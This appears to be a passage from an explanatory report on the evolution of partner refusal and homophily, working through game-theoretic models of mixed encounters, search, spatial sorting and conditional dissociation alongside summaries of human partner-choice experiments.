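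Suppose everyone accepts their own type. Some individuals also accept the other type and never check whom they have met. The rest check, refuse the other type, and lose d per encounter by checking. If b is zero or positive, selection never favours checking, because accepting the other type causes no loss. Losing d also rules out the mutual refusal that was possible with a positive b, since anyone who stops checking immediately avoids that loss, even if everyone on the other side still refuses.

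Now let b be negative, and write L for the loss, so that L = −b. Checking helps a type-1 individual only when it meets a type-2 individual who would have accepted. If Q is the share of type 2 that accepts everyone, checking pays if

L × (1 − x) × Q > d.

In an evenly split population with a = 5, L = 1 and d = 0.1, checking pays only if more than 20% of the other type accept everyone. The average payoffs are:

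| | Type 1 earns | Type 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Everybody checks | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Only type 1 checks | 2.4 | 2.5 |

If nobody checks, an individual that starts checking raises its payoff from 2.0 to 2.4. If everybody checks, an individual that stops raises its payoff from 2.4 to 2.5, because the other type refuses it anyway. Neither situation is stable, but it is stable for only one type to check. If only type 1 checks, a type-1 individual that stops falls to 2.0, and a type-2 individual that starts falls to 2.4. The same holds with the types reversed.

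The types are then completely segregated, and the type that accepts everyone but is refused earns more than the type that refuses. Both types face the same payoff structure, although an observer might conclude that one is tolerant and the other is not.

When the two types are equally common, the starting mix of strategies determines which type ends up checking. Otherwise, the minority type tends to check. If type 1 makes up 90% of the population and d is 0.15, a type-1 individual can save at most 0.1 by checking, while a type-2 individual can save up to 0.9, so only type 2 checks. If d exceeds what either type can save, both go on accepting everyone and bear the losses. In an evenly split population, this happens when d is above 0.5.

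The lopsided outcome also requires that the share of checkers can differ between the two types. If individuals copy the rule for checking from members of both types, the evenly split population settles at 80% checkers and 20% accepters in each type. Everyone then earns 2.4, and one encounter in 50 is between different types and goes ahead.

### When one side gains and the other loses

The two partners in a mixed encounter may get different payoffs. If a type-1 individual gets b₁ and a type-2 individual gets b₂, the derivation applies to each type separately, and each type's own payoff determines whether it should accept.

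| Mixed encounter | Example | What selection favours | Do mixed encounters go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain | A farmer and a baker trade | Both sides accept | Yes, once some on each side accept |
| Both lose | Antoci and colleagues' example of a dinner that pairs someone who wants to check a phone with someone who wants to talk | Both sides refuse, until one side refuses completely | No, unless checking costs too much |
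| One gains, the other loses | A defector meets a cooperator | The loser refuses and the winner accepts | No, if the loser can recognise the winner cheaply enough |

Take the donation game with v = 1.5 and c = 0.5, in a population with 60% cooperators. If everyone accepts everyone, a cooperator earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average, and a defector earns 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. A cooperator that refuses defectors earns 0.6. Once all cooperators refuse, defectors earn nothing. If both types lost from mixed matches, refusal would become neutral for one type as soon as the other stopped accepting. Here defectors gain from mixed matches and have no reason to stop accepting them, so selection keeps cooperators refusing for as long as defectors remain willing.

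When checking a partner's type has a cost d, rare defectors gain some protection. Checking saves a cooperator c each time it meets a defector, so it raises the cooperator's payoff only if defectors make up more than d/c of the population, which is 10% when c = 0.5 and d = 0.05. Below that share, cooperators who accept everyone do better than those who check, and the remaining defectors can exploit them.

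### Experiments in which people choose their partners

Several experiments have let people make and break ties while they play a prisoner's dilemma. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) compared networks that stayed fixed, changed at random every round, or could be altered by the players. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the design. Groups of about 20 online recruits started with a random fifth of all possible links. In each round, a player either paid 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100 points, or did nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another.

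In the networks that players could alter, the experimenters picked pairs of players at random after each round, 10% of pairs in one condition and 30% in another. They told one member of each pair what the other had just done and let that member make or break the link between them. Cooperation declined over time in the fixed networks, the randomly shuffled networks and the 10% condition. It stayed high in the 30% condition because players tended to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators. This fits the sign condition, since a cooperator lost 50 points per round from a link to a defector and gained 50 from a link to another cooperator.

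Players in these experiments can change strategy, unlike the fixed types in the model. According to Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), defectors were twice as likely to turn cooperative after others had shunned them, so refusal converted some defectors as well as separating them from cooperators. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people in fast-changing networks cooperate partly to attract new partners, even if their current neighbours defect.

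Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, came closer to the model of mutual consent. Groups of 24 people played 12 rounds, starting with five partners each, and could see what every player had done in up to five previous rounds. At regular intervals they could make a set number of changes to their links. Anyone could cut a link, but both players had to agree to a new one, whereas in Rand and colleagues' experiment the player the experimenters picked could impose a link on the other.

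When players could change partners every round or every third round, cooperation mostly stayed between 80% and 100% until it collapsed near the end of the game, whereas it declined steadily in fixed networks. A chance to change every third round was enough to make a significant difference, although Rand and colleagues' results had suggested that changes would need to be much more frequent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to players' freedom to choose their partners and to the need for consent.

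The study measured sorting by comparing the network's links with those expected if the players' positions were shuffled at random. Links between two cooperators were more common than expected for most of the game, and links between cooperators and defectors were rarer. Links between two defectors were about as common as expected.

Under the sign condition, cooperators should refuse defectors, because they lose one point per round to a defector. But when players could make changes every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of the links that defectors proposed and rarely cut existing links. Only 10% of all changes were cuts. Much of the sorting arose because defectors were more than twice as likely to propose a link to another defector as to a cooperator.

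Wang and colleagues then ran 12 more games with different payoffs:

| | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two cooperators | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator with a defector | −1 | −5 |
| Defector with a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| Each of two defectors | 1 | −1 |

With the modified payoffs, link cuts rose to 22% of all changes. Cooperation approached 100% in many games and lasted until near the end. In the last rounds, as defection began to spread, sorting increased sharply because cooperators cut their links to defectors and defectors cut their links to each other.

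A cooperator's payoff from a defector was negative in both versions, so its sign alone cannot explain the difference. Part of the explanation is that players could make only a limited number of link changes. With the original payoffs, adding a cooperator gained four points per round, while dropping a defector saved only one. But in some games almost everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round, so players had hardly any links left to add. Even then, cooperators who met defectors mostly started defecting instead of cutting the link.

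The payoffs may explain why. A cooperator facing a defector can cut the link, which gives 0, or defect in return. Under the original payoffs, defecting raises the cooperator's payoff from −1 to 1, so it is better than cutting the link. Under the modified payoffs, defecting raises it only from −5 to −1, so cutting the link is better. When players can change strategy, whether they should refuse a defector therefore depends on the payoff between two defectors as well as on the cooperator's loss. Cooperation rose even though the modification also doubled the penalty for cooperating with a defector instead of defecting, from two points to four, which should have made cooperation harder.

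Only 108 people took part in the 94 games, so many of them played repeatedly. Wang and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for this, but the evidence on the modified payoffs still comes from a small number of games.

In *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011), participants played a separate repeated game with each partner, so they could cooperate with one and defect against another. Cooperation was again higher when participants could break links, and they mostly broke links with defectors.

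Charging people to replace a partner does not necessarily undermine cooperation. Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann (2013), in *Costly partner switching in human social networks reduces linking*, used payoffs of €0.25 for mutual cooperation, €0.40 for defecting against a cooperator, −€0.10 for cooperating with a defector and nothing for mutual defection. Each new link was free, cost €0.10 or cost €0.50, depending on the condition. People formed fewer links when they were charged, but cooperation stayed high. Even the highest charge was worth paying in a game of 30 rounds, since a cooperator who replaced a defector with another cooperator gained €0.35 per round and recovered the €0.50 within two rounds. Charging for information may do more damage, as *Know Thy Neighbor* argues that costly information about other players can hurt cooperation when partners can change.

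*Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* reports a much larger experiment, with 2,675 participants, that varied how much people knew about others' reputations and whether they could change partners. Reputations influenced whom people chose, but the level of cooperation depended only on whether ties could change. This is hard to explain if cooperation survives only because cooperators identify defectors in advance and refuse them. Cutting ties after a bad experience, or the threat of doing so, may be enough to sustain cooperation.

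Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, asked whether such results depend on the kind of people involved. Cooperation might need people who care about others' payoffs, or egoists might also cooperate to attract and keep profitable partners. The researchers classified participants as egoistic or prosocial, then placed them in networks that were all egoistic, all prosocial or half of each. Prosocial participants fostered cooperation. Melamed, Simpson and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, found in an experiment with 1,080 people that inequality affects how cooperation is distributed within networks whose ties can change.

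Outside the laboratory, cooperators can end up together without refusing anyone. Smith et al. (2018), in *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, followed a population whose members often moved between camps. Cooperative people still lived together, but the best predictor of how much a person cooperated was how much their current campmates did, so people seem to have adjusted their behaviour to match those around them. Smith et al. conclude that their data do not fit models with fixed cooperative and selfish types, including models of partner choice.

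## What changes when each interaction uses up a chance for another?

The sign condition in the last section applies when accepting one partner leaves every other partner available. Selection then favours refusing the other type only if the cross-type payoff b is negative. But many interactions rule out others. A bird that pairs for the season cannot take a better mate until the next, and the house next door can hold only one household. In such cases, refusing a mixed encounter preserves the chance of a better one, which can be worth more than b even when b is positive.

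### The value of waiting

This report uses its own simple search model and numbers. Suppose an individual meets one potential partner per period and can pair only once. With probability x, the partner is of its own type and pairing gives a payoff of a. Otherwise, the payoff is b, which is less than a. A payoff one period later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is between 0 and 1, because the individual may die or the season may end first.

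Let V be the value of holding out for one's own type. With probability x the individual gets a now, and with probability 1 − x it faces the same situation a period later, which is worth δV today. So V = xa + (1 − x)δV, which gives

V = xa / (1 − δ(1 − x)).

An individual that meets the other type can take b or wait, and waiting is worth δV. It should accept only if b ≥ δV. With a = 1 and δ = 0.9, the cut-off depends on how common the individual's own type is:

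| Own type's share of those it meets | Lowest b worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.89 |

Suppose b, the payoff to each partner in a mixed pair, is 0.6, and one type makes up 90% of the population. A majority member refuses minority partners, because waiting is worth 0.89 to it. A minority member would accept a majority partner, because waiting is worth only 0.47 to it, but majority members refuse it. Both types therefore pair only among themselves. Majority members average 0.99 by holding out, only slightly more than the 0.96 they would average by accepting everyone. Minority members average 0.53, but would average 0.64 if the majority accepted them.

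At b = 0.6, an individual refuses the other type once its own type makes up more than a sixth of those it meets. At least one of the two types is always more common than that, so at least one always refuses.

If δ is 0, the future is worth nothing, so the cut-off is 0 and the sign condition returns. As δ approaches 1, the cut-off approaches a for both types, and individuals refuse any b that is less than a. Between these extremes, the size of the payoffs matters as well as their order. For example, adding 10 to both payoffs raises a to 11 and b to 10.6. The majority's cut-off is then 9.8, which is below b, so the majority accepts the minority. The extra 0.4 from interacting with its own type no longer justifies a delay.

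Economists use the same kind of rule. In the two-sided search model of *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (2021), agents accept any partner worth at least as much as their own expected payoff from searching. In *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (2025), a match forms only if its total value exceeds the sum of what the two sides expect from continuing to search. The two rules can give different results when partners can choose how to divide the value. If b is 0.7 in the example, a majority member still refuses an equal split, because waiting is worth 0.89 to it. But the pair produces 1.4 in total, which is more than the 0.89 + 0.47 = 1.36 they expect from waiting. If the minority member gave up 0.2 of its share, the majority partner would get 0.9 and the minority member 0.5, so both would do better than by waiting.

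The probability x refers to the individuals still searching, whose mix of types can differ from the population's. Suppose 90% of newcomers belong to the majority and individuals leave the search when they pair. If each type pairs only with itself, minority members take longer to find a partner, so they accumulate. Once arrivals balance departures, the search pool is 75% majority and 25% minority. The majority's refusal to mix has thus raised the minority's share of the pool, which makes the minority choosier. At those shares the cut-offs are 0.87 for the majority and 0.69 for the minority, so the minority would also refuse a b of 0.6.

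### Models in which only the ranking matters

Some models have no cost of waiting at all. Riedl and Smead (2026), in *Strategic Origins of Network Structure*, study individuals who keep their strategies but change their partners. Each individual divides its outgoing links between the types, and in each round it shifts them towards the type that pays more. The rule is a replicator dynamic for links: the share of links going to a type is multiplied by that type's payoff and divided by the average payoff. After ℓ rounds that begin with random mixing, the share of links going to one's own type is

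x·a^ℓ / (x·a^ℓ + (1 − x)·b^ℓ).

The minority from the search example, with x = 0.1, a = 1 and b = 0.6, starts with 10% of its links going to its own type. That share reaches 59% after five rounds and 95% after ten. In the search model this minority was willing to accept the majority, but here it turns away because it loses nothing by redirecting a link, so a small advantage is enough. Even with b = 0.95, the minority ends up linking only to its own type, although it takes 43 rounds for half its links to go there.

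A network is stable in this model if nobody can raise their payoff by redirecting a link. With two types, each prefers either its own type or the other, which gives four possible networks. If both prefer their own type, they segregate. If both prefer the other type, all links run between the types. If both prefer the same type, that type becomes a core to which everyone links. Riedl and Smead prove that these outcomes don't change when the same amount is added to every payoff or when one type becomes more common. Adding a constant does affect the speed, and with 10 added to both payoffs, the minority in the example needs 60 rounds instead of five to send half its links to its own type.

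As with compulsory matching in the last section, the sign of b has no effect, because everyone must link to someone. Links in this model also don't require consent. In the donation game, cooperators and defectors both earn more from a cooperator, so both link to cooperators and the network does not segregate. In the last section, cooperators could refuse defectors, which left defectors with one another. Without refusal, ranking therefore produces segregation only if each type does best with its own kind.

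Riedl and Smead also use the model to infer payoffs from observed networks. For a karate club that split into two factions, the fitted payoffs imply that members of both factions preferred ties within their own. But the fit depends only on the ratios between payoffs, and the model assumes that payoffs are positive, so the fit cannot show whether ties across the factions were harmful or merely less rewarding. Under the sign condition, that difference determines whether people should refuse such ties.

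They also applied the method to links between US political blogs, and inferred that blogs gained by linking within their own political camp. When they deleted the best-connected blogs from the data and refitted the model, the inferred incentives stayed the same until about 40% of the blogs were gone. Deleting blogs at random had no systematic effect. They conclude that removing prominent accounts leaves echo chambers in place unless it also changes what people gain from their links. This is plausible, but the data recorded existing links, so the remaining bloggers could not respond to the deletions.

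### When places are limited

Space is another limit, because a neighbour of one type takes a place that one of the other type could have had. In *Game Theoretical Interactions of Moving Agents*, Yu and Helbing (2009) simulated two groups on a 49-by-49 grid with 40% of the sites empty. Each individual plays with up to four nearest neighbours, adds up the payoffs, and then moves to the empty site within its range where its total would be highest.

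In one simulation, a neighbour from one's own group was worth 1 and a neighbour from the other group 0.5. The groups separated into stable clusters, even though every mixed encounter had a positive payoff. An individual with four neighbours from the other group earns 2, but it would earn 4 with four from its own. When own-group neighbours were worth 0 and other-group neighbours 1, the groups mixed.

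The ranking determines which kind of neighbour is better, but it determines the choice between two sites only when they have the same number of neighbours. Three neighbours from the other group are worth 1.5, more than one neighbour from one's own group, so an individual offered only those two sites would move into the other group's area. The sign of b determines whether a neighbour is better than an empty site.

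Yu and Helbing compare their result with Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. In the version they describe, people live along a line, and each wants at least four of the eight nearest neighbours to belong to the same group. Anyone who is dissatisfied moves to the nearest spot that meets this condition. The groups segregate even though nobody looks for the best place or objects to living in a mixed area.

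One group can also gain from contact that harms the other. In another of Yu and Helbing's simulations, members of group 1 earned 1 from any neighbour, while members of group 2 earned 1 from each other and −1 from group 1. Group 1 kept approaching group 2, which kept moving away. (These payoffs come from the figure's caption. The main text gives group 1 a payoff of 0 from group 2, but its explanation of the pursuit requires a positive payoff.)

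In the last section, one side's refusal was enough to stop an encounter. Here, group 2 can refuse only by leaving, and its pursuers can follow. Yu and Helbing compare this to one group replacing another in a city district. A few newcomers make little difference to the residents, but they attract others, and eventually the residents leave.

When individuals could also copy their most successful neighbour, the pursuing group took over. Where the two groups meet, pursuers gain and evaders lose, so evaders tend to copy pursuers.

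Defectors also pursue cooperators, but with a different result. With payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.4 for defecting against a cooperator, −0.2 for cooperating with a defector and 0 for mutual defection, movement and copying together produced far more cooperation than copying alone. Cooperators formed clusters, which broke up when defectors arrived and formed again elsewhere. One likely reason for the difference is that pursuers in the first simulation earn 1 from each other, so they still do well after everyone has joined them, while defectors earn nothing from each other. A defector surrounded by four cooperators earns 5.6, but only 4.2 once one of them copies it.

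The paper's general explanation of these patterns is weaker than its simulations. The paper argues that if neighbours from the same group give each other no payoff, the groups will mix when the two payoffs in a mixed pair add up to more than zero and separate when they add up to less. This assumes that every move raises the population's total payoff, but a pursuer's move can lower its new neighbour's payoff by more than it raises its own.

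### Leaving a partner after a bad outcome

Individuals often cannot tell what type a partner is until they have interacted with it. They can still leave afterwards, which researchers call conditional dissociation. *Principles of cooperation across systems* describes it as a social version of the foraging rule of staying in a patch while it is good and otherwise moving on.

In *Leave and let leave*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014) examined whether this rule can sustain cooperation by itself. Pairs play a prisoner's dilemma each round and stay together until one partner leaves or dies. Unpartnered individuals are paired at random and know nothing about each other's past. Each individual always cooperates or always defects, and has a fixed rule for whether to leave a partner who cooperated and whether to leave one who defected. When individuals die, newcomers tend to copy strategies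 that earn more.

The important strategy cooperates and leaves only defectors. Suppose its users make up a share s of the singles, and the rest are defectors. With the paper's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a defector needs a new partner every round, so it earns 4s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 3s on average. A cooperator spends one round with each defector it draws, but L rounds with each cooperator, where L is the average life of a cooperative pair. Its average payoff per round is

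3Ls / (Ls + 1 − s).

Setting the two payoffs equal gives the stable mixes below.

| Average life of a cooperative pair | Cooperators among singles | Cooperators in the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds or fewer | no stable cooperation | no stable cooperation |
| 6 rounds | 54% | 82% |
| 10 rounds | 61% | 91% |
| 20 rounds | 64% | 96% |

Cooperators make up a much smaller share of singles than of the population because most of them are in lasting pairs. In the 10-round case, defectors are 9% of the population and 39% of the singles. A single defector therefore draws another defector 39% of the time, more than four times as often as it would if partners came from the whole population. Cooperators are paired with cooperators 94% of the time, and defectors are paired with cooperators 61% of the time. The index of assortativity is the difference, 0.33, even though every new pair forms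 at random.

Cooperators must also be common enough at the start. In the 6-round case, they die out if they make up less than about 12% of the singles. In the simulations in *Leave and let leave*, populations whose members lived 5 rounds on average hardly cooperated, while those whose members lived 50 rounds reached high cooperation from every starting population tested. With an average lifetime of 20 rounds, populations settled into either low or high cooperation and sometimes switched between them.

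A delay in finding a new partner did not weaken cooperation in the model. Defectors separate more often, so they lose more from any delay.

Leaving does not depend on the sign of the payoff from a defector. A cooperator earns 0 from a defector in this game. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, analysed a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, in which it earns −1. Every payoff in their game is exactly 1 lower. If pairs break up by chance with probability ρ each round, stable coexistence requires

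ρ < (b − c)² / (b + c)²,

where b here means the benefit and c the cost. The limit is 1/4, so cooperative pairs must last more than four rounds on average, as in *Leave and let leave*. The constant makes no difference because leaving only replaces one partner with another.

The constant matters again if leaving means living alone. In Khodarinova and Webb's *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, players who end a partnership receive a fixed payoff per round from then on. This helps cooperation only if the payoff is neither so high that players would leave even good partnerships nor so low that they would stay with defectors.

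Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on 264 students, who played for at least 60 rounds under one of three sets of rules. Players cooperated 56% of the time when they could leave and pairs otherwise broke up with probability 1/6. They cooperated 72% of the time when pairs broke up with the same probability but nobody could leave, and 32% of the time when everyone changed partners every round. Players chose to stay 92% of the time when their partner had cooperated and 53% of the time when their partner had defected.

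When players could leave, cooperation hardly changed over the 60 rounds, which supports the prediction that cooperators and defectors coexist. Cooperation was lower than the 82% the model predicts, partly because many players stayed with defectors. It was also lower than in pairs that had to stay together, where players could punish a defector by defecting in return.

*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in simulations. Its strategies could respond to a partner's whole history by defecting or leaving. Averaged over a wide range of benefits and pair lifetimes, the option to leave raised cooperation by 42%. The two results concern different timescales. The students played for about 40 minutes, and those who had to stay together began with 64% cooperation. The simulated populations evolved over many generations and repeatedly collapsed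 into full defection, but they escaped it faster when individuals could leave.

The option to leave can also undermine cooperation. If everyone cooperates with a new partner from the first round, a mutant can defect, leave and do the same to the next partner, always earning the highest payoff. Graser and colleagues therefore find that stable cooperation has to begin with one or more rounds of mutual defection, which make it unprofitable to defect and leave.

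They also compare two strategies that defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards. If the partner defects after the first round, one strategy leaves, and the other stays and defects from then on. The better response depends on how likely the next partner is to be another defector. Suppose the benefit is 3, the cost is 1, and each pair has a 20% chance of breaking up after every round. Staying with a defector yields 0 per round. A new partner who cooperates yields an expected total of 8, and another defector yields an expected loss of 0.8. By this report's calculation, leaving is better if more than one in eleven singles are willing to cooperate. Graser and colleagues prove that wherever staying is better than leaving, unconditional defectors are already taking over.

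### When the safer partner pays less on average

So far, individuals have compared average payoffs. They may also care about risk, particularly if they can manage only a few interactions and need a minimum income. Stewart, McCarty and Bryson (2018), in *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline*, model people who divide a fixed number of interactions between their own group and another. In the main example, each person has five interactions. An interaction within the group always pays 0.5, while one with the other group pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.6.

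Anyone who simply maximised average income would always choose the other group. But in the model, income affects success through an S-shaped curve, so that falling below a certain level does great damage. As a simplified version, suppose that people only need their five interactions to bring in a minimum total:

| Minimum total needed | Chance of reaching it with own group only | Chance of reaching it with other group only |
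|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 68% |
| 4 | 0% | 34% |

In a good economy, where people need little from their interactions, dealing with the other group is almost as safe as dealing with one's own and has a higher payoff. As the economy declines and the minimum people need rises, dealing only with one's own group becomes the safer choice. If the minimum rises further, people can reach it only by luck, and they do better with the other group again. Stewart and colleagues call this "gambling for redemption".

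They then assume that an interaction between groups happens only if both individuals are willing. In the last section, mutual refusal was a weak equilibrium when b was positive, because an individual that offered to interact lost nothing if the other side refused. Here a failed attempt uses up one of the five interactions, and that interaction would have yielded 0.5 within the group. If a share y of the other group is willing, an attempt yields 0.6y on average, so even someone who ignores risk should try only if y is above 83%.

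A population that has withdrawn into its groups therefore tends to stay there. In the simulations, a declining economy quickly pushed people towards their own group, and they did not return when it recovered, although everyone would have been better off if they had. Rising inequality had the same effect without any overall decline. The poorer 90% turned to safer interactions, and the richer 10% copied them. Falling inequality did not reverse the change.

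Stewart and colleagues compare US states across the presidential elections from 2008 to 2016. In states with more unequal incomes, people reported a wider gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other, even after the analysis allowed for differences between elections. This pattern fits the model, but it would also appear if hostility between parties increased inequality, which Stewart and colleagues consider possible. The comparison also does not measure whether people avoided the other party's supporters because dealing with them was risky.

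## Does homophily evolve when both kinds of encounter pay?

Under the sign condition, selection does not favour refusing the other type when mixed encounters have a positive payoff. Fu and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2012 that homophily evolves under a wide variety of conditions, even when the other type is the more rewarding partner. Pouria Ramazi, Ming Cao and Franz Weissing reworked nearly the same model in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Homophily and Heterophily* (2016) and reached the opposite conclusion. In both studies a type is an inherited tag, such as a beard colour.

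### Choose, meet, interact

In Fu and colleagues' basic model, each of N individuals carries one of M tags and has a preference p between 0 and 1. In each period, an individual first chooses to be open either to its own tag, with probability p, or to other tags, with probability 1 − p. It then meets a random member of the population, and the two interact only if each is open to the other's tag.

Two individuals with the same tag therefore interact with probability pᵢpⱼ, and each gets a payoff of a if they do. Two with different tags interact with probability (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ), and each gets b if they do. When a meeting fails, both get 0. If p were 0.5 for everyone, three-quarters of meetings would fail.

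At each step one individual reproduces, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. The offspring usually inherits its parent's tag and preference, but with probability v it gets a random tag, and with probability u a random preference. Selection is weak. In most of the simulations, someone who earned 1 per encounter would be only 0.5% more likely to reproduce than someone who earned nothing, so chance and mutation do most of the work. This allowed Fu and colleagues to calculate the long-run distribution of preferences exactly. The average p exceeds 0.5 if a > Kb, where

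K = ν(μ + ν + 2)(M − 1) / [ν(μ + ν + 2) + (μ + 2ν + 3)M].

Here μ = uN and ν = vN are the expected numbers of preference mutants and tag mutants in every N births. The formula gives these values for the settings of one set of simulations, in a population of 50:

| Number of tags (M) | Preference mutants (μ) | Tag mutants (ν) | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.91 |
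| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.47 |

In the last row, the average individual leans towards its own tag even if an encounter with another tag pays twice as much.

The result also holds under a more realistic assumption about meetings. If each individual meets someone of its own tag with probability w and otherwise meets others as before, the condition becomes a > (1 − w)Kb, which is easier to satisfy.

### Why K can fall below 1

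Under weak selection the shares of the tags drift by chance, and relatives tend to carry the same tag. With ten tags and ν equal to 1, two random individuals share a tag 55% of the time. Half the time both have inherited it unchanged from a common ancestor, and in a tenth of the remaining cases they match by coincidence. If the ten tags were equally common, nine meetings in ten would be between different tags, which would favour heterophily.

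If preferences mutated so often that relatives no longer shared them, K would equal the ratio of mixed meetings to same-tag meetings, 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. With μ = 1, K is only 0.56, because relatives tend to share a preference as well as a tag. Two homophilic relatives therefore usually accept each other, and two heterophilic relatives usually reject each other.

If tags mutate very often, they all stay about equally common and K approaches M − 1, which is 9 for ten tags. So K depends largely on tag diversity and is low when most individuals have the same tag.

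At the other extreme, if both mutation rates approach zero, Fu and colleagues find that selection favours every preference above 1/√3, or about 0.58, regardless of b and the number of tags. This is because the population then has a single tag nearly all the time. Two individuals with preference p interact with probability p², and p² averages 1/3 when preferences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so selection favours preferences with p² above 1/3. But in a population with one tag, p measures only how willing an individual is to interact with anybody, so selection for a high p does not favour refusing anyone.

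The average p can be near 0.5 even when most individuals are not indifferent. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, with three tags and a/b equal to K (5/9), strongly homophilic and strongly heterophilic individuals are both more common than those in between.

### Estimates for people and animals

Fu and colleagues applied the model to existing data on social networks and estimated the average p for several species. All their estimates were above 0.5:

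| Population | Trait | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | Sex | 0.68 |
| US adults | Age | 0.67 |
| US children | Sex | 0.54 |
| US children | Race | 0.65 |
| Adults and children in India | Age | 0.53 |
| Dolphins | Sex | 0.60 |
| Colobus monkeys | Sex | 0.66 |
| Zebras | Sex | 0.66 |

If everyone has the same preference, a same-type meeting is about 4.5 times as likely to lead to an interaction as a mixed one when p is 0.68, and about 1.3 times as likely when p is 0.53.

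Fu and colleagues argue that homophily is widespread even where people might gain more from partners with different skills, and that a value of K below 1 would explain this. But the estimates do not test the threshold, because nobody measured a or b. The estimates also depend on the assumption that observed ties are successful matches between individuals who met. If dolphins of the same sex simply spend time in the same places, the method would attribute some of their ties to preference.

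### When everyone is either homophilic or heterophilic

Ramazi and colleagues simplified the model and made selection much stronger. Their simulations had 1,000 individuals and ten tags. An individual's chance of reproducing was proportional to its payoff, so individuals that earned nothing left no offspring. Tags and strategies each mutated in one of every 1,000 births.

Their first model allows only the two extremes, p = 1 and p = 0. Let D be the probability that two random individuals carry different tags. The average payoffs are

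Homophilic: a × (share of homophilic individuals) × (1 − D among them)

Heterophilic: b × (share of heterophilic individuals) × (D among them)

Each strategy does better as it becomes more common, so a population of only one strategy is stable, whichever it is. The simulations began with equal numbers of both strategies and ten equally common tags, which made D 0.9. A homophilic individual then averaged 0.05a and a heterophilic one 0.45b, so homophily had the advantage only if a was more than nine times b.

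Ramazi and colleagues tested 20 values of a/b, with 100 runs each. Heterophily took over in virtually all runs when a/b was 6.5 or less, and homophily took over when it was 7.5 or more. Near 7 either could win, often after a long period of coexistence. The threshold is below 9 because chance makes some tags slightly more common, and homophilic individuals with those tags gain. At a/b = 7, the two strategies earn the same once about 26% of homophilic individuals share one tag.

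For ten tags and these mutation rates, Fu and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 0.56, less than a tenth of the value in the simulations.

### Why only one tag survives

When homophily took over, nine of the ten tags disappeared. If everyone refuses other tags, carriers of a tag interact only with each other, so their average payoff is *a* times the tag's share of the population. A tag that is slightly more common than the others therefore earns more and spreads.

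Suppose one tag starts at 19% and the other nine at 9% each. If individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, the first tag's share rises to 33%, 69% and 98% over the next three generations. The same thing happened to the snails in the basic game, but more slowly, because a snail still earned something from meeting the other coil, while these individuals earn nothing in a mixed meeting.

Once a single tag remains, a homophilic individual accepts everyone it meets, as an indiscriminate one would. Individuals with different tags were segregated for a while, but the segregation eliminated all but one tag. Several tags can persist only if something protects the rarer ones.

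Heterophily has the opposite effect. When everyone is heterophilic, a carrier of a tag with share x earns b(1 − x), so rare tags have the advantage and all ten tags stay about equally common.

In Fu and colleagues' model, homophilic populations also tend to have one dominant tag, although mutation and chance sometimes quickly replace it with another. The two studies differ on whether such a population is evidence that homophily evolves.

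### Adding individuals that accept everyone

Since both payoffs are positive and a failed meeting yields 0, Ramazi and colleagues saw no reason for individuals to limit themselves to one kind of partner. Their second model adds a strategy of interacting indiscriminately. They again ran each setting 100 times, now for 5,000 generations. The results depended on which payoff was larger.

When a was greater than b, heterophily disappeared and one tag spread to the whole population. Indiscriminate and homophilic individuals then behaved identically, so chance alone determined their shares, which were roughly equal on average.

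When a was less than b, homophily disappeared and the tags remained diverse. Indiscriminate individuals became the largest group, but heterophilic ones survived alongside them. Their survival is surprising because a heterophilic individual does worse than an indiscriminate one with the same tag. It turns down encounters with its own tag, which have a positive payoff, and gains nothing by doing so.

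The explanation is that heterophilic individuals tend to carry rarer tags. Suppose there are only two tags, a is 0.2 and b is 1. In a population of 100, everyone with the common tag is indiscriminate, and a quarter of those with the rare tag are heterophilic:

| | Number | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Common tag, indiscriminate | 60 | 0.52 |
| Rare tag, indiscriminate | 30 | 0.66 |
| Rare tag, heterophilic | 10 | 0.60 |

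Among carriers of the rare tag, indiscriminate individuals earn more than heterophilic ones. But most indiscriminate individuals have the common tag and therefore meet their own tag more often, so their overall average is only 0.57, compared with 0.60 for heterophilic individuals.

The sign condition comes from comparing individuals of the same type, and that comparison still holds here. Refusal lowers the payoff of every heterophilic individual, but heterophily can persist because of the tags its users happen to have.

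### Separate tendencies that evolve gradually

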